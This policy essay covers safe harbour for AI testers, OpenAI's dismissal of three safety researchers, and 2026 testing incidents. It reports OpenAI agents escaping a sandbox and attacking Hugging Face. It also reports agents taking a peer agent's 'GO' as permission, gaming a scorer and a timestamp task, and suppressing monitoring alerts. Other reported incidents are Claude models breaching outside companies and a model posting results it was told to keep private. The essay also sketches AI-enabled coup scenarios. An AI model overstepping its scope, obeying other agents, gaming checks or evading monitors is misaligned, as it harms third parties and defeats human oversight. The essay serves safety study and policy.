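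In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, published standard safe harbour terms for AI research. An organisation that adopts them promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties make claims over authorised work. The announcement doesn't mention suspended accounts. It lists Anthropic among the organisations that use HackerOne, but names no AI developer that has adopted the new terms.

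The terms cover only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a model under test unexpectedly accessed another company's servers, the tester would have the developer's support but no promise from the other company.

CyberScoop compares the HackerOne terms with the Justice Department's 2022 announcement that it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research. The department defined such research as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw. Racist output from a chatbot isn't obviously a security flaw, so the policy less clearly protects someone who tests for it than someone who tests whether the chatbot leaks passwords.

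Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic did well on them in the study of the White House commitments. A bounty helps researchers learn what the company wants them to look for, but it doesn't have to specify what will happen if they look for something else.

Researcher access programmes give selected outsiders deeper access or free credits, but the company chooses who gets in. Longpre and colleagues found that some applicants never heard back, and that researchers believed it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

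Invited assessors now have much clearer terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the conditions that Apollo Research announced for its work inside OpenAI, where a team of six will spend four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

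Apollo knows before it starts what it may publish and what it may have to leave out, although thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. A researcher with an ordinary account has only the terms of service for guidance.

### How much research does fear prevent?

Nobody seems to have counted the AI tests that people dropped because they feared a lawsuit or the loss of an account. The closest figure in the safe harbour paper comes from a 2023 news report, in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social media platform X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them.

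There is more evidence from software security. *Under Pressure* (2026), a small pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, found that 69% of respondents said somebody had threatened them or their employer with legal action, such as a lawsuit or arrest. This figure doesn't show how many people abandoned projects because of the threats. It also combines two professions, and most of the journalists covered criminals and data breaches, which probably attracts more threats than testing a chatbot does.

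In an interview study described on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, security researchers said they had abandoned projects and avoided whole subjects. One participant said "there's just not enough legal certainty". Some withheld their findings, which left flaws unrepaired and made the researchers targets for thieves. Others carried on despite the legal risk. *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (Schneier, 2018) announced an earlier report based on interviews with 20 researchers and hackers. They described technical and ethical limits on their work as well as legal ones, so the law only partly explains what researchers avoid doing.

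*Research Threats*, an online archive, listed 75 confirmed legal threats against good-faith security researchers by July 2026. The latest came after a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched Windows flaws and code to exploit them. Microsoft replied that the researcher hadn't followed its disclosure process, and critics accused the company of threatening a criminal investigation. The archive includes only threats that became known, so it can't show how common they are.

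Some of this evidence carries over to AI, because the same American laws apply and testers still need permission from an owner who may dislike the results. Fear of losing an account should matter more in AI, because a security researcher can often buy a program and attack a copy at home, whereas the owner of a closed model can cut off a tester's access at any time. AI testers also have fewer established customs to follow.

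Lawsuits are probably a smaller part of the problem. The AI testers in the safe harbour paper had lost accounts, and the paper's examples of legal action against researchers came from other fields. Applying the 69% to people who test models would be a mistake. The interviews are a better guide because they show why someone drops a project or withholds a finding, and the safe harbour paper describes much the same behaviour among AI researchers.

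### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Employees can face the same uncertainty when they work with outside testers. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. Some of the alleged conduct involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

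The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator, while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so people can monitor it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the fullest account of the firings. OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news site published details of its Astra model's design. It suspected three of its researchers of passing secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that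 some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site, and the researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". The table compares the reasons they say they heard with their replies.

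| | Reason reportedly given | Reply | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood | Whether any rule then in force prohibited Signal |
| Balesni | He used disappearing messages | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, removed company secrets and kept his managers informed | Whether OpenAI thinks the permission covered what he sent |
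| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | What OpenAI objected to, since it says the access itself wasn't a problem |

OpenAI denies that its rules were unclear. In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also alleged, without giving details, a breach of trust that went beyond the events in the letter. They denied firing anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

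Neither the statement nor the letter quotes the policies. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the use of Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that OpenAI hadn't approved it. That could mean that a written rule prohibited Signal, or only that no rule allowed it. Korbak considers disappearing messages a basic security precaution. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled.

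If OpenAI's account is right, the three people it dismissed may have broken rules they understood. Even so, their former colleagues know that the company dismissed people over contact with outsiders, but not exactly what it punished. Someone who used to put the risk of calling METR at 2% might now put it at 15%, even if OpenAI hasn't changed its policy.

There are signs that unclear rules make staff afraid to speak up, though the evidence comes from people OpenAI fired. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang warned remaining staff that they could be next "without being told why". OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

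People also dispute whether safety advocacy had anything to do with the dismissals, and the public evidence does not settle it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three had publicly criticised the industry or the company in the weeks before they were fired.

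OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a staff memo in which a research leader "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. He regards the new rules as an early test of whether the company means it. He accepts that OpenAI may have good legal and ethical reasons not to discuss individuals. But OpenAI could publish its rule on sharing without discussing anyone.

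The case also strengthens the call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, which set out how employees can report a danger and what protection they get. These policies reveal little or nothing about a model, so the usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply. OpenAI has already published its policy, but that wouldn't have settled Korbak's case, because he says he was doing his job, not reporting a danger. Employees also need a published rule for ordinary work with outsiders.

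Anthropic's rule is more definite. According to Hindustan Times, the company told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. This makes most conversations easy, because employees may share anything outside those categories, but it wouldn't have settled every question in the OpenAI case. Balesni's proposal asked companies to avoid certain architectures, and an employee could reasonably wonder whether discussing it with METR would count as sharing information about architectures.

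### Leaving room for judgement

One reasonable argument for leaving rules somewhat vague is that people can follow a precise rule to the letter and still defeat its purpose. If a rule requires only that a test machine have no internet connection, an engineer can comply and still connect it to a second machine that is online. A rule that requires "suitable isolation" covers that workaround and others nobody has thought of.

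Precise rules also go out of date. Instructions written for someone typing prompts into a chatbot are of little use when hundreds of agents are running at once. For example, a sharing policy that OpenAI had written a year earlier would hardly have covered the Hugging Face investigation. Even Longpre and colleagues, who want clearer rules, accept that the definition of good faith may have to change as models pose new risks.

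When rules are unclear, discretion mostly helps people who know how the person in charge will use it. An employee can ask her manager what "suitable isolation" means, and a researcher with friends at the company can ask them, but others have to guess.

A company can keep the general rule and add examples to it. For the isolated network, it might list one set-up that is always acceptable, such as a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. It might also list one that needs approval, such as a link to another company's test server, and one that is never acceptable. The company can add unexpected cases to the list as they come up, without rewriting the rule.

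A simulation offers some indirect support for including examples in red-teaming instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers into 45 versions. An AI attacker then followed each version against five models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, while explicit definitions of harm were associated with fewer. Instructions also worked better when they named either a broad area of risk or one very specific harm than when they named something in between.

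The attackers were models, and their instructions told them what to look for, not what they were allowed to do, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to examples in a rule about permission. Feffer and colleagues also cite earlier concerns that very specific instructions may confine testers to a narrow range of attacks. Staff could likewise treat a list of permitted tests as complete and never propose others.

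A company can give advance rulings on cases the list doesn't cover. The tester describes her plan to a named person and gets a written answer before she starts. Suppose that, for the researcher in the first example, the time and trouble of asking count as a loss of 1, and that she has an 85% chance of a yes. A yes lowers her risk of a penalty to 1% and gives the test a net value of 8 to her. If the answer is no, she loses 1. On average, asking is worth about 6.7 to her, whereas testing without asking would leave her 5 worse off. The company could publish its rulings with the names removed, so that the next person needn't ask.

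The scheme depends on quick answers, because a tester with a Friday deadline won't wait three weeks for permission. Each answer also has to bind the company, as long as the tester described her plan honestly and kept to it. If the company could decide afterwards that she should have known better, she would again have to guess what the rules allow.

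## What part did unclear or missing rules play in the testing incidents of 2026?

Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a clearer instruction might not have stopped them. OpenAI's rules for its staff were a bigger weakness. Employees saw warning signs for weeks before the attack, and the company has since promised clearer rules on when to raise an alarm and who can stop a test. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins the same month. They began with a configuration error and a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

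### The instructions to OpenAI's agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, a model has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI says in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it ran the tests without the filters it uses on its public models. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that encourage those models to stay within bounds. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

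Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

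The instructions clearly restricted each agent to the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another route. At least some agents also understood that this ruled out attacking other companies. One wrote in its reasoning that its instructions were to attack the target, "not external HF" (Hugging Face), and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

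That agent knew its limits but accepted an exception from somebody with no power to grant one. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, so they had reason to cooperate. It is now training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. A few agents refused, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

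The agents also had no good way to give up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the specified way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198 unsolved tasks. It now rewards models in training for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

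The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn more about a scorer whose rules they had misunderstood. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators didn't have time to check those classifications closely.

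If OpenAI had told the agents how it really scored them, they would have had less reason to attack anyone. But they could then have cheated straight away, and the test would have measured nothing. It would have been better to remove the impossible tasks and give the agents an accepted way to report any that remained.

OpenAI's training had also undermined the company's own limits. In one training task, an agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, but its tool couldn't set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training system rewarded it for finishing. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used for the research model. A written limit may have little effect on a model that has repeatedly been rewarded for getting around limits.

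### What OpenAI's staff did with the warnings

Staff or their monitoring tools noticed something wrong several times before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack of 11–13 July.

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
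| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of a shared service | OpenAI closed the known gaps, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

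Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The clearest failure to act was the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, when responders already knew that the agents were using a message board and trying to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision and cites no rule that the staff applied. The staff may have had no rule for such a case, or one that left the decision to their judgement.

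OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The company acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. On 27 June, staff could reasonably have taken unusual network traffic from a hacking test as a sign that the test was working. A security specialist might not know how much it matters when agents start organising themselves, and an alignment researcher might never see the alert.

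The same division affected the restart on 7 July. The security team had closed the route it knew about, and rebuilding the service had incidentally wiped the message board. But the leaders in charge hadn't understood that agents were using shared services to communicate, so they didn't address that behavior. By the next day the agents had set up a new board.

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Reversing its earlier default, the company now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so under the new rule staff would have been expected to pause if OpenAI had classed it as severe enough. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have done so, because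 in August it was still working out which behaviour belongs at which level of severity.

The outside investigators didn't examine how staff had acted. They agreed with OpenAI to leave out the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The evidence about what staff did therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's account and from employees who spoke to the press.

### The warnings about monitoring

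OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents' work, but not on the July tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests.

Months before the attack, two employees told top executives they worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* report carried by DT Next. The newspaper saw emails in which they raised the concern. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that OpenAI had dismissed those concerns or acted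 too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes no denial of the emails. OpenAI itself found that its monitors didn't cover the July tests, which supports the employees on the main point.

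If their account is right, executives knew about the gap and chose to go ahead, so nobody had misread an unclear rule. OpenAI either had no rule against starting such a test without monitoring or let executives waive one. A rule they could not waive would have taken the decision away from people with a release date to meet.

Monitoring might still not have been enough. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run, and nobody did on 27 June.

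### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test that used another company's environment, then got into an outside organisation's real systems. In one, the model published software that 15 real systems installed, including one at a security company whose credentials Claude then used, as Fortune (2026) reported. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

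A configuration error had left the internet connection open. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, not to deliberate escape attempts by the models. When two organisations share a test, each can easily assume that the other has checked the network. If a written rule had specified who had to check it and when, someone would probably have caught the error before the first run.

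The limits on OpenAI's agents were clear enough that some agents cited them while breaking them. Claude's instructions included the false claim that it had no internet access, which made the limits harder to recognise.

Anthropic called the incidents more of an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems fair for the open connection, but less so for what the models did next. Of the three models, only the research model stopped when it concluded that the system it had broken into wasn't part of the exercise. The other two may have had weaker evidence that their targets were real. Still, the difference suggests that a model's caution can partly make up for a bad instruction.

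Nobody stopped the models while the tests were running. Anthropic had left off the safety monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions of Claude, according to Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*. None of the three organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. The company found the incidents only when it went back through more than 141,000 test runs, a figure reported by Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

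Anthropic suspended its cyber tests and then wrote the practices that it now asks outside evaluators to follow. Several of the practices directly address these failures.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

DT Next reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge. If a company learns of an attack only afterwards, its monitoring has failed in some way, but that alone doesn't show whether the company had no rule on monitoring or had one that staff ignored.

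The UK's AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite the report when they note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If agents from several developers do this, the wording of OpenAI's instructions is less likely to be the main explanation.

### A clear instruction that failed

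OpenAI had told another unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private. Transformer reported in July that the model broke through its restrictions, reached the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. That instruction left little room for interpretation. It would have been less clear if another part of the task had told the model to publish something, but Transformer mentions no such conflict.

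OpenAI kept a log of the model's misbehaviour and withdrew the model from internal use until researchers could control it better. One of OpenAI's safety researchers said the company had since improved the safeguards and resumed using the model. OpenAI evidently didn't think rewording the instruction would be enough.

The incident happened no later than about 11 May, at least ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July. That was two months before the attack on Hugging Face and around the time other agents began leaving each other messages. If OpenAI noticed it promptly, the company had early evidence that a capable model might ignore both an explicit instruction and the barrier meant to enforce it.

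Stronger barriers can fail as well. In late September, OpenAI revealed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. A review found earlier cases that nobody had detected. The company paused training of its most advanced models.

### Does a clearer scope change what a model does?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models with the instructions and harness from one of its public products. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. In preliminary experiments, using the product's instructions and harness could reduce the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the rate with the generic prompts.

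The effect is large, but the result doesn't show how much of it came from clearer rules. OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so either could account for most of the improvement. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of runs or the original rate, and it names the product as Codex in one passage and ChatGPT in another. The product's instructions also encourage the model to avoid harmful actions in general, which isn't the same as telling it exactly which systems it may access.

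Even a hundredfold reduction could leave a problem when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If 700 agents attack under the old set-up, about seven would still attack under the new one, and a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board in July. But seven agents would have far fewer partners to encourage them, so the reduction in a large group could be more than hundredfold.

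To isolate the effect of a clear scope, a developer would have to keep the model, harness and tasks the same and vary only the description of what is allowed. One group of agents might receive no limits, another a general instruction to stay within the test, and a third a list of permitted machines and an order to leave all others alone. Half of each group could also have permission to report a task as impossible. Some tasks would need to be impossible, because OpenAI's agents strayed furthest on those. The developer could then count how many agents in each group tried to reach a simulated outside system.

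### Sorting the causes

The table gives the most likely main cause of each failure, though several had more than one cause. The judgements about staff rules are less certain because the companies haven't released the full internal procedures that applied at the time.

| Incident | What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents attacked systems outside their task | Clear rule not followed |
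| | Agents accepted permission from one another | No rule, as far as OpenAI has disclosed |
| | Agents kept trying to solve impossible tasks | No rule on when to give up |
| | Agents got out of the sandbox | Technical fault |
| | Staff didn't stop the tests after early warnings | Unclear rule |
| | Monitors didn't cover the tests | No rule, or one that executives could waive |
| Anthropic | The test environment had an open internet connection | Technical fault, made worse by an unclear division of responsibility |
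| | Models attacked real companies | Unclear rule, because the instructions misdescribed the network |
| | Monitors didn't cover the tests | No rule, as far as Anthropic has disclosed |
| OpenAI's results on GitHub | A model published results that it should have kept private | Clear rule not followed |
| OpenAI in September | A model got past new safeguards | Technical fault |

The technical faults don't excuse the missing rules. A rule couldn't have listed the flaws that OpenAI's agents used, because nobody had known about them, but it could have specified who must notice when a sandbox fails and what they must do. One of the GovAI researchers quoted by Gioino said that testing with safeguards switched off, together with too little red-teaming, was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't name one.

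### Would publishing the rules beforehand have helped?

Publishing the rules would have had the best chance of changing the outcome in the case of OpenAI's monitoring. If the company had published a list of the activities it monitored, an outside expert could have asked why its most dangerous cyber tests weren't on it. The two employees who emailed executives could also have pointed to a public promise. But executives already knew the tests weren't monitored and had a release date to meet, so it's impossible to tell whether outside criticism would have come in time or changed their minds.

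The decision on 27 June is different because on-call staff needed a definite rule. A private instruction to stop any run in which agents break out of their assigned environment would have served them as well as a published one. Publication might have helped indirectly, since a company that has to write such a rule for the public may discover that it doesn't have one. OpenAI couldn't have copied a federal standard, because the government hadn't finished its testing framework by then and has since kept it secret.

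Anthropic and its partner mainly needed to agree on a checklist, which they could have done in private. If other developers had published their checklists, the two companies might have copied a step for checking the internet connection, though nothing in the published accounts shows that either lacked good advice.

Publishing a rule does little to restrain a model that already has the rule in its instructions and ignores it. Publication could affect a model that searches for information, as OpenAI's agents did when they read the ExploitGym paper. Public information about the test misled them about how OpenAI would score them and helped trigger the attack. An accurate description of the scoring might have removed that motive, but it would also have told them how to cheat.

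There is better evidence that publishing incidents helps. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. Nine days after that disclosure, Anthropic announced what it had found and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Had OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident in May, Anthropic might have begun its search two months earlier. OpenAI's own responders might also have taken the alert on 27 June more seriously if everyone at the company had known that one of its models had already got out.

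## Does publishing the rules make developers and governments more accountable?

A published rule lets outsiders see what a developer or government has promised, and makes a broken promise harder to explain away. But it doesn't show whether the developer or government keeps that promise. Checking requires inside access, and so far the companies have largely decided who gets access and what those people see.

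### What outsiders can do with a published rule

Suppose a developer adopts this rule: no hacking test may run unless a monitor is reading the model's reasoning and a named person on duty can stop the test. If the developer publishes it, five things become possible:

1. Outsiders can compare what the company does with what it promised.
2. They can notice if the company later drops the monitor or the named person.
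3. They can object that the rule is too weak, for instance because it covers only hacking tests.
4. They can check whether officials hold rival companies to the same rule.
5. An employee whose manager orders a test without the monitor can point to the text and object.

Outsiders can spot a change or criticise a weak standard with little more than the published text. Steven Adler compared two public versions of OpenAI's framework and found that the company had dropped a requirement. An independent analyst quoted in Transformer read OpenAI's published biology tests for its o1-preview model. He couldn't tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. He could raise the problem only because OpenAI had published both the definition and the results.

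An employee can cite a private rule just as well as a public one when she objects to an executive waiving it, but publication helps her because the executive then risks having to explain the waiver to journalists and customers. That risk is small if nobody outside will find out about the waiver.

Publishing a rule doesn't show whether the developer follows it. If a developer promises to monitor a test but leaves the monitor off, the public finds out only through an accident, a leak, a lawsuit or an inspection. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Readers could not have learned that number from OpenAI's policies. It comes from the company's own reports, and the incidents are not confirmed cyberattacks.

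It is also hard for outsiders to check equal treatment from the text of the rules alone, because they need to see the decisions too. Under the federal framework, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders can't catch a mistake. It proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish the criteria for trusted partners, and that government-sponsored research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the classified benchmarking. These centres don't depend on developers for money. The extra check would take time, and the review lasts 30 days at most.

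If the criteria were published, a company that officials turned down could argue that it qualified. To show that officials had accepted a weaker rival, it would also need to know who the partners were.

### Internal use and the concentration of power

When a company releases a model, users find its faults and complain, and the company often fixes them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such feedback, and that most disclosure duties begin only at release. Outsiders may therefore have only the published rules to judge a company by, and they have few ways to check whether it follows them.

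*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that if nobody checks, a few insiders could direct very capable unreleased models towards their own ends, and neither the public nor the government would know until it was too late. Most of its authors worked at Apollo Research, including Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

The scenario starts with a company that uses its best model to speed up AI research. Under its assumptions, better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If the model helped cut it to a ninth instead, the company would make two years' ordinary progress in one. Each better model would then help to build the next. Because the gains would come from software, the company wouldn't need new data centres, which are one of the few signs of progress that outsiders can see.

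An executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the newest model could use it to write persuasive propaganda, find people's psychological weak points and plan operations too complex for a small group. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk. If models did most of the conspirators' work, a small group might be enough.

A government could also abuse this kind of access. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes a head of state who takes strategic advice from AI and puts systems loyal only to him into the armed forces. It also describes a chief executive who gives models secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. The models would keep those loyalties if customers or the army later used them.

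These scenarios depend on large assumptions. One group would have to get far ahead of everyone else, AI would have to do most of the research, and colleagues would have to miss what was happening or go along with it. But rules on access would be worth having even if a coup were unlikely, because they would also stop an executive from using a model without safeguards to find out which employee had spoken to a journalist.

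Stix and colleagues want each company to write an internal usage policy that specifies which employees and AI systems may use a given model, and for what. Security researchers with clearance might have full access, and sales staff little or none. Access would narrow as models became more capable. A board would make the final decisions on internal deployment, and a technical team would monitor use. They suggest modeling technical controls on those for nuclear weapons, which prevent any one person from acting alone.

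But the paper would keep most of this from the public. Staff with access would read the usage policy, and a government agency might too. Everyone else would get an outline, which could include the safety thresholds that apply before internal use, who sits on the board, and the board's oversight procedures. The paper warns that more detail about internal models could push rivals to race.

That is a good reason to keep a model's capabilities secret but a weak one for withholding the rules on access, which reveal almost nothing about the model. Relying on officials is also awkward if they might misuse the models themselves. Leicht's *Locked Down*, written just after the White House declined to publish its testing framework, accepts that governments will take more control of advanced AI for security reasons. He argues for security measures that spread some of the power instead of only concentrating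 it.

Forethought recommends that developers put rules against helping with coups into their terms of service and model specs. Such rules would be useful for the public version of a model, but they would do much less to stop someone inside the company who can use a version that doesn't refuse requests. The developer would also need a rule about who gets that version.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote about society at large that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Without a published rule on access, outsiders can't tell how widely OpenAI distributes the power to direct its own unreleased models.

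### Does liability make published rules weaker?

A common objection to publication is that fear of liability leads companies to make their rules vague or remove promises from them. State laws on safety frameworks may already have this effect. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives companies some reason to worry, because one of its two claims relies partly on what OpenAI told the public about its testing.

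The fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group would each owe $200,000. A court could count far more violations, but a cautious lawyer would probably worry more about the state's demands for OpenAI's profits and for changes to its practices.

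Developers have weakened their published rules, but the known cases don't show that liability was the reason. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, nine months before California sued OpenAI, and the press connected the change with competition. OpenAI's revised framework lets it take rivals' releases into account, which also suggests competition. A company under that pressure could relax a private rule just as easily, and nobody outside would know. The objection therefore seems to be a better argument for careful penalties than for secrecy, because companies will prefer to promise nothing if the penalty for a small breach they report is the same as for a large breach they hide.

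### Does publication reassure people falsely?

False reassurance is harder to deal with because a company can publish a rule in good faith and still be wrong about what happens inside. For example, a company might promise to monitor all internal use of a model, but the monitoring can fail. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A reader who trusted such a promise would have been safer without it, because she might then have asked questions.

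Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Transformer's article proposed whistleblower protection or third-party audits as the missing check.

Outside checks have limits too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI. He said it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much beyond the settings in which people test a model. But checking whether staff followed a rule is easier than predicting what a model will do. An inspector with the right logs can find out whether a monitor was running on a given night, provided the model couldn't alter them.

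Other industries that handle dangerous products don't rely on publication alone. Stix and colleagues reviewed how governments oversee biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides before anyone may sell them, and added experimental aircraft and test reactors for comparison. In the United States, a company needs a special Federal Aviation Administration certificate before test-flying a new aircraft. Stix and colleagues also mention inspectors based at nuclear sites as a possible model for AI companies. These examples support outside verification, but the paper compares legal systems and doesn't measure how much publication alone changes conduct.

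### Substitutes for publication

If the public can't check a rule, perhaps someone else can read and check it for them. The table compares four ways to arrange this.

| | Who sees the rule | Who can act on a breach | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor | The auditor and the company's board | The board, and the state where the law requires an audit | The company chooses and pays the auditor |
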